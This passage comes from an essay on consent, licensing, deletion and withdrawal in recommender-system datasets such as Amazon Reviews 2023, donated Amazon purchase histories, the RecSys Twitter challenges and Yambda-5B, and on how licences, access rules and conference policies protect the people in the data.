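The profiles made little difference in the main test, in which a language model had to predict a shopper's exact next action. GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time with the profile and 22.1% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The profiles did help it predict the general type of action. A researcher who needed only the exact prediction could have left out the profiles, which were the most identifying part of the data.

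A company can reach more people. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers who had opted into testing a new feature and agreed to data collection. But these customers may have cared mainly about getting access to the feature, so their consent is probably weaker evidence of support for research than consent to a separate request like the one Berke and colleagues made.

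He, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected web browsing histories for *ORBIT*, a recommender benchmark. They got consent from 1,747 people and paid $0.40 for each submission that passed their checks. They then replaced every page a person had visited with a similar one from a collection of 87 million public pages, and published 1,024 sequences. Hiding the exact pages would make it much harder for an acquaintance to find someone, but the data still reveals a person's interests because the replacements have to stay close to the originals for the test to be realistic. For example, pages about divorce would probably be replaced with other pages about divorce.

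Researchers can also test a recommender without collecting anyone's history. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), 15 people ran the tests on their own computers and sent back only scores and summary statistics. One test was to predict their future Amazon purchases. They used Claude models through their own accounts, so their de-identified records presumably still passed through Anthropic's servers. All 15 were affiliated with the research team, so it is unclear whether ordinary shoppers would do the same work. Outsiders also can't check the scores or try a new method on the same data.

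| Source | People | Amount of data | What people agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berke and colleagues | 5,027 | 1.85 million purchases | Sharing their history, with possible publication |
| *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* | 3,526 | 31,865 sessions | Data collection while testing an Amazon feature |
| He and colleagues | Up to 1,747 | 1,024 browsing sequences | Release of a de-identified version |
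| Wang and colleagues | 51 | 692 sessions | Four weeks of recorded shopping |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 54.5 million | 571.5 million reviews | Amazon's terms, with no request from researchers |

In *SimTrace*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe detailed datasets from user studies as costly, small and usually limited to one platform. They instead generated 1,513 artificial sessions across five simulated shops. Their system still starts from real customers' activity logs, so it reduces but does not remove the need for real data.

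### Rights of access as a route to data

Berke and colleagues relied on an Amazon page that let customers export their orders. Amazon took the page offline in March 2023, and the researchers had to stop collecting data on 20 March. Amazon has a newer tool for requesting personal data, but requests can take days. Researchers using it would have to bring participants back later to finish a survey designed to take four to seven minutes, and many would probably not return.

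*Why we crowdsourced 5000 Amazon shoppers’ purchases*, a blog post about the project, argues that research shouldn't depend on companies' goodwill and recommends laws that let people obtain and share their data. California has such a law, but the United States has no general right of access, so a study that relied on state laws would miss customers in many places.

Europeans have stronger rights. The GDPR lets people get a copy of their data and, in many cases, have a company send it directly to another organisation if technically feasible. The blog post warns that people can't delegate their GDPR rights, which can make it hard to give researchers access. This matters less for data donation, because participants can download the records themselves. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring a few very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users, and third parties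 that users authorise, continuous access to the users' data.

### What volunteers' data can replace

Amazon Reviews 2023 covers almost 11,000 times as many people as the donated dataset but has only about 300 times as many records, because the volunteers' histories are much longer. The donated dataset is about as large as the widely used MovieLens-1M.

The bigger obstacle is the number of products. The part of the data that Berke and colleagues analysed in their later study has 1.8 million purchases of about 910,000 different products, an average of about two purchases per product. MovieLens-1M has about 270 ratings per film. A recommender can't learn much about what buyers of a certain tent also buy if only two people bought the tent. It could learn to predict the next type of product, since the same purchases fall into 1,619 categories averaging more than 1,100 purchases each.

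A small group of volunteers is more useful for testing a recommender that was trained on product data from elsewhere. Suppose researchers hid one purchase from each of the 5,027 people and a method found 7% of them. Chance could move that score by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, which is more than many differences between published methods. Hiding several purchases from each person would reduce the uncertainty, and most of these histories are long enough to allow this.

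Donated purchases are also better evidence of what people buy than crawled reviews are. In studies cited by He and colleagues, people wrote reviews in only 1% to 2% of their interactions with items, so crawled reviews leave out most of what someone looked at or bought. But the donated Amazon data contains no reviews, so it can't be used to test whether a model can write a review in someone's style. For that, researchers would have to ask volunteers for their reviews as well.

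A few thousand people can be enough for studies of shoppers themselves. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19 With Purchases Crowdsourced* (2025) used the donated histories to compare demographic groups before and after the pandemic began. It found that COVID-19 increased online buying only temporarily, and that purchases in 2022 were no higher than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced. Crawled reviews would be poorly suited to this question because they don't include reviewers' age or income.

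Many researchers still combine data collected with consent and data collected without it. He et al. criticise datasets made without explicit consent, but the public part of their own benchmark includes four categories of Amazon Reviews 2023. *Personalization Matters* (2026) reports informed consent from the five people in its user study and also uses the 2023 Amazon reviews. Its ethics statement says that in practice people should know how a system uses their review histories and be able to withhold or delete them, a choice the reviewers in the Amazon dataset never had.

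A larger donated test set would be affordable. At the rates Berke and colleagues offered, payments to participants came to about $18,000, or $3.60 per shared history, not counting the recruitment sites' fees or staff time. At $3.60 each, matching the 52,361 people in the filtered Amazon beauty benchmark would cost a little under $190,000, and matching all 54.5 million reviewers nearly $200 million. Finding enough volunteers might be harder than paying them. Berke and colleagues sought only a tenth as many people as the beauty benchmark includes, and they still had to add a second recruitment site because Prolific had too few eligible Americans.

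## Licences, access controls and withdrawal of datasets

If user 5520, the invented Amazon reviewer, deletes her review of the divorce guide, it stays in Amazon Reviews 2023 because the files have no live connection to Amazon. McAuley's laboratory would have to visit the page again and compare it with the file to learn that she had deleted the review.

### Where the review goes next

McAuley Lab also publishes files already split for training and testing, so researchers can compare methods on the same rows. Other laboratories make their own splits. The last of user 5520's eight reviews was of a guide to divorce. If a laboratory combines the product categories and hides everyone's last review, that book becomes the answer every method tries to predict for her.

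On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, at least two accounts other than McAuley Lab's have uploaded Amazon Reviews 2023 under their own names. Both copies repeat the lab's description, and they had 1,275 and 1,312 downloads in a month. One program may download a file many times, so these figures don't show how many people downloaded the copies. If the lab took down the original, the copies would remain available if they contain the reviews themselves, but would stop working if they only fetch the reviews from the lab's server.

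The description lists a page for reporting bugs and an email address for collaborations or "other questions", but no way for a reviewer to have something removed. User 5520 could send an email anyway, and she might have a legal right to erasure in Europe. But the copies on the other two accounts also list the laboratory's address, and the laboratory can't edit those accounts. She would also have no way to find the copies on researchers' own computers, or the models that may have memorised her review.

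Researchers also keep using old versions of a dataset after a newer one appears. *Cross-Representation Knowledge Transfer for Improved Sequential Recommendations* (February 2026) tested recommenders on MovieLens-1M and on filtered files from the 2018 Amazon collection. A review deleted in 2019 could therefore be missing from the 2023 crawl but still be used in a 2026 experiment.

### Licences

Publishers have several ways to keep some control over a dataset, and they differ mainly in who has to act.

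| Control | Who enforces it | What happens when someone deletes a review |
|---|---|---|
| Research-only licence | The publisher, through complaints or lawsuits | Downloaded copies keep it |
| Access on request | The publisher, before the download | Copies keep it, but the publisher knows whom to contact |
| Duty to delete | The publisher in principle, each user in practice | Users should remove it from their copies |
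| Code goes to the data | The publisher, on its own computers | The publisher removes it once |
| New numbers for users and items | Nobody, because the protection is in the file | Copies keep it |

Amazon Reviews 2023 has none of these. The header of its Hugging Face page lists a language, some tags and a size, but no licence. Researchers therefore have neither written permission to pass the files on nor a rule against doing so. A licence would only partly solve this, because the reviewers own their text and the laboratory can't give away their rights. The laboratory could still set conditions for using its files, such as a ban on re-identification.

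MovieLens-1M's terms forbid commercial use and redistribution without permission, while the newest MovieLens releases let people share copies under the same terms. Yelp limits its open dataset to academic, non-commercial use. Normally, only the publisher can enforce these licences. The people whose ratings are in the files are not parties to them and would seldom learn of a breach.

The best evidence on whether users respect these limits comes from face recognition. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. Microsoft had released one of them, the face photograph collection MS-Celeb-1M, for non-commercial research only. Of the 21 code repositories the researchers found with models trained on it, three kept the non-commercial limit and 18 offered the models under licences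 that allow commercial use.

Some of those 18 may not have broken any rule, because Microsoft's licence was unclear about trained models. That ambiguity is a weakness, because a company that would never train a product on a research-only dataset can download a model that somebody else trained on it, with much the same result. A recommender trained on Yelp reviews could spread the same way.

### Access on request

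A publisher can ask people to apply before they download data. McAuley keeps the 2014 Amazon collection online mainly so that researchers can reproduce old results, and asks them to get in touch for the larger files. Anyone can download the smaller files, which include a list of ratings without text and the reviews of people who wrote at least five in a category. Asking people to get in touch therefore mostly protects what occasional reviewers wrote, and leaves open the longer histories, which are easier to identify.

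A stricter system would record each applicant's name and purpose and set a date for deleting the files. Peng and colleagues recommend case-by-case decisions for riskier datasets, citing as an example the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used data on children and their families. The main drawback is the staff time required, which a laboratory may not have ten years after its grant ended. But even if the publisher approved nearly everyone, it could use the list of recipients to tell them about a correction or withdrawal.

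### The tweets that participants had to delete

The most ambitious attempt to make deletions reach other people's copies of a dataset came in the 2020 edition of the RecSys Challenge, an annual contest linked to the main conference on recommender systems. Twitter supplied about 160 million training examples from one week and 40 million examples from the next, split evenly between tuning and the final test. Each example paired a user with a tweet, and teams had to predict whether the user would like, reply to, retweet or quote it.

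*Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) describes how Twitter removed rows from the dataset on the contest website when people deleted a tweet, closed their account or made it private. Twitter also planned to give the teams a list of the deleted users and tweets, which every team had to remove from the files it had already downloaded. The rule covered both the training and test data.

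Twitter could require this because its developer policy already obliged people who used its data to honour deletions. Neither this paper nor the one on the following year's contest reports any check of the teams' copies, so it is unclear whether they complied. The list also created a small risk, because a dishonest participant who kept the old files could use it to identify the tweets that people had wanted to hide.

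The organisers also replaced user and tweet identifiers with hashes, and the words of each tweet with the numbers that a language model uses for pieces of words. They thought that people could, and probably would, reverse this, but argued that it would reveal nothing private because every tweet was public. To avoid revealing which tweets a person had seen and ignored, they drew negative examples from all the tweets by accounts the person followed, including ones the person may never have seen.

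Belli and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed, shared dataset is fundamental to reproducible research, but put users' wishes first. They expected too few deletions to shrink the dataset much. That was reasonable for a contest lasting a few months, but probably not for a benchmark that stays in use for ten years. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) reports that 92,326 of 300,000 sampled tweets (31%) were no longer available. *Scalable Privacy-Compliant Virality Prediction on Twitter* (2018) reports an average of 4,000 removal notices per second, compared with about 8,000 new tweets per second.

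Losing even a small part of a test set can change a method's score. Suppose a method is right about 80% of the tweets that people later delete and 70% of the rest. If people delete a tenth of the test set, the same method's score falls from 71% to 70%. A researcher who tests a new method on the remaining tweets and compares its score with the old 71% would be comparing results from two different test sets.

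This is less of a problem during a contest, because the organisers can score every team on the same version. Belli, Tejani and colleagues (2021), in *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset*, describe a second contest with about a billion examples and the same rule. They accepted that teams which trained early might have an advantage, since the dataset only shrank. They expected the effect to be small because teams retrain their models often and had to use the latest version. After a contest, the fair solution is to rerun the old methods on the current data, which is possible only if their code is still available.

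Neither paper measured how much the deletions changed any score, so their effect on reproducibility is unknown. The contests show that a company can organise this when it runs the site and sees every deletion. A laboratory that crawled Amazon would have to check 571.5 million reviews again or persuade Amazon to supply a list of deleted reviews.

### Sending the code to the data

A publisher can also keep the data on its own computers. A researcher sends in a program, the publisher runs it, and the researcher gets back only the scores. If a user deleted a review, the publisher could remove it from the only copy of the dataset.

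For the final test of the 2021 contest, teams uploaded their code, and the organisers ran it on a machine with one processor, 64 gigabytes of memory and a 24-hour limit. They did this to discourage slow methods, not to protect privacy, and teams still downloaded the training data.

The main drawback, as the limits on that machine show, is that the host has to pay for the computing and decides how much each team gets. Few large language models could finish such a test on one processor. Researchers also can't inspect the rows to see why a method fails. Still, a hidden test set would help prevent contamination. The publisher would need to check the output, because a program could otherwise return people's histories along with its score.

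### New numbers for users and songs

Yandex, a Russian technology company, protected its users by changing the data. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) released 4.79 billion events from the company's music service, mostly song plays. They cover 11 months and a million users chosen at random from those who had been reasonably active. The average user has about 4,790 events, compared with about ten reviews per person in Amazon Reviews 2023.

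Most releases give new codes only to people. Yandex also replaced every song, album and artist with a number. For each event, it published

time = ⌊(actual time − time of the first event) / 5⌋ × 5,

in seconds. This hides the calendar date and rounds each time down to a multiple of five seconds.

Renumbering the songs improves privacy. The Netflix attack worked because anyone could look up a film by its title, whereas a colleague who knows someone's favourite song can't search this file for it. But the file still shows each track's length, which tracks share an album and how often people play them, so someone might work out which numbers stand for well-known songs. The dates are also weakly protected, because every event is shifted by the same amount, so anyone who could date one event could date all the others. With histories this long, a few recognised songs and times might be enough to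 single a person out. Ploshkin and colleagues call the data anonymised but don't report any attempt to re-identify people.

Turing Post goes too far in claiming that there is "zero risk of sensitive data exposure" on the grounds that the listening histories were never public. Some people publish what they play on sites such as Last.fm, and a partner may already know a person's playlists.

The licence terms for the Yambda-5B dataset are unclear. Its download page limits use to scientific and research purposes, but Turing Post gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. People can download the dataset without applying for access, and the page recorded 9,188 downloads in a month.

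Researchers do not get track titles or lyrics, but Yandex supplies a numerical summary of the sound of most tracks. Withholding titles would do little to hide what Amazon reviewers bought, because a review usually mentions the product, such as a bed rail.

### What happens after a withdrawal

Several recommender datasets are no longer available from their publishers. JKU's *LFM-1b Dataset* contained more than a billion records of what Last.fm users played. The university has withdrawn the files because of licence problems, but on the dataset's page it still provides code for analysing them and asks anyone who uses them to cite the original paper. The page has no request to delete existing copies. Sav (2023), in *Annotations Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, notes that a dataset of more than 1.5 million beer reviews is unavailable at the request of BeerAdvocate,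 the site they came from. Influential papers from 2018 or later used it, though their authors may have obtained it before the withdrawal. Neither dataset's stated reason for withdrawal mentions an objection from the people in the data.

The Netflix data has stayed in use longest. Contestants still had copies after Netflix cancelled the second contest in 2010, and some RecSys papers still used the data in 2013. In 2025, nearly 19 years after the release, Ploshkin and colleagues named the Netflix Prize among the outdated datasets that researchers have to rely on. They mentioned it only in passing, so this doesn't show how common such use is today.

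Peng and colleagues counted uses of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a set of campus camera recordings, after both went offline in April 2019. In a sample of one in five papers that cited them or datasets made from them, the researchers found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers from 2020, which suggests totals of about 270 and 365 for that year. They couldn't find the original DukeMTMC files anywhere, but two datasets made from them were still online. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites an earlier count in which 116 of about 135 later papers had used such derived versions. This suggests that taking down the laboratory's page for Amazon reviews would have little effect unless the filtered files were also removed.

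Withdrawing a dataset can make matters worse. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M disappeared along with the dataset's web page, so people with copies could no longer check what it allowed. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a huge collection of images and captions, argues against closing datasets because this does little about the underlying problems and stops outsiders from examining the data. That is a good reason to let auditors keep access, but it hardly justifies leaving display names on an open download page.

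### Formal deprecation

Deprecation means officially retiring a dataset and telling people to stop using it. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, looked at six datasets whose creators had withdrawn or cut them. Only the creators of one, Tiny Images, had asked people to delete their copies. The researchers propose that creators publish a report that covers:

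- why they are retiring the dataset
- how they will end access and deal with copies and derived versions
- how users can appeal
- when each step will happen
- who may still use the data afterwards, for example for audits or as legal evidence
- how conferences should check that new papers don't use it

The report would have a permanent identifier and a place in a central directory. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) adds that the sites hosting datasets could give each revision a new version number and keep the report online after the data is removed. Some creators have moved on to other work and will never write a report, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) would let outside bodies, such as government agencies or public-interest groups, publish their own lists of retired benchmarks. It also allows for partial changes.

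The 2014 Amazon collection would be a good candidate for a partial change. McAuley could withdraw the files that contain display names and release copies that omit only those names. Ordinary recommenders don't use display names, so researchers could still reproduce nearly all the old results.

These measures are voluntary, but regulators can sometimes require deletion. Luccioni and colleagues describe a US case against Ever, a photo app company that had misled customers about its use of their pictures. The settlement required Ever to delete both the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had developed with customers' photos.

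### Conference rules and compliance

Conferences have influence because researchers want to publish there. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has some of the most detailed rules. Under its code of ethics, authors should respect dataset licences and avoid datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors to state the licence of every dataset they used and, for scraped data, the source website's terms. Authors could answer "no" if they explained why. That year, anyone submitting a new dataset to the datasets and benchmarks track also had to describe it in a standard machine-readable format.

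RecSys is a conference of the ACM, an international computing society, so it comes under the ACM's policy on research with human participants. Authors must follow the laws and ethics rules that apply where they work and be ready to show that they did. The policy adds little protection for people whose reviews are crawled, since ethics boards seldom examine research that uses them.

Under the NeurIPS checklist, someone who tested a recommender on Amazon Reviews 2023 should report that the dataset's Hugging Face page lists no licence and that Amazon's terms forbid data mining. Reviewers could ask about either point, but the checklist answer wouldn't automatically lead to rejection.

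Audits have mostly checked whether readers can find the data, which is the easiest thing to check. Sav reviewed 100 highly cited papers on recommender systems from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 61 linked to all their datasets, 31 to some and eight to none. Peng and colleagues found that only six of 60 sampled papers on faces gave a web address or similar details for the data. In 42 of 446 cases, they couldn't tell which dataset a paper had used, which would also prevent a conference from checking whether the data had been withdrawn.

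*TEDI* (2025) sets more demanding criteria for a dataset's documentation: a licence, coverage of the original sources' licences, an explanation of how the creators pseudonymised the data, and a limit on collection to what is necessary. The Hugging Face page for Amazon Reviews 2023 meets none of these criteria, though it describes the fields and sizes thoroughly. No published audit appears to have checked how many recommender papers obey their datasets' licences or honour deletions.

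### Leaving responsibility with each user

At present, most of the responsibility falls on whoever downloads the data, partly because only they know how they plan to use it. A laboratory that published reviews in 2014 couldn't have foreseen that language models would search them for clues to people's identities. Data users also control their own copies, and some creators are no longer around to answer questions. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work already earns little credit, and that further duties might discourage people from sharing data at all.

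*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) has dataset users consider whether to share their modified version or link to the original. Linking would often be better for privacy, because more people would receive any correction to the original. It is also reasonable for users to name the exact version they tested and keep to its terms.

But relying on users means that thousands of people have to make the same judgement, usually with less information than the publisher, who could leave out a field once for everybody. They also have little reason to be strict, since a researcher who avoids the Amazon data can't easily compare a new method with earlier ones. User 5520 would have to find and persuade each of them.

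Peng and colleagues argue that responsibility should depend on who can prevent harm and not only on who is to blame. They would divide it among dataset creators, conference committees and dataset users. Dividing responsibility is more convincing than leaving it all to users, but they assume that everyone involved is willing to cooperate. User 5520's former husband would not submit a paper or read a deprecation notice, so only limits on what the file contains and who can download it would hinder him.
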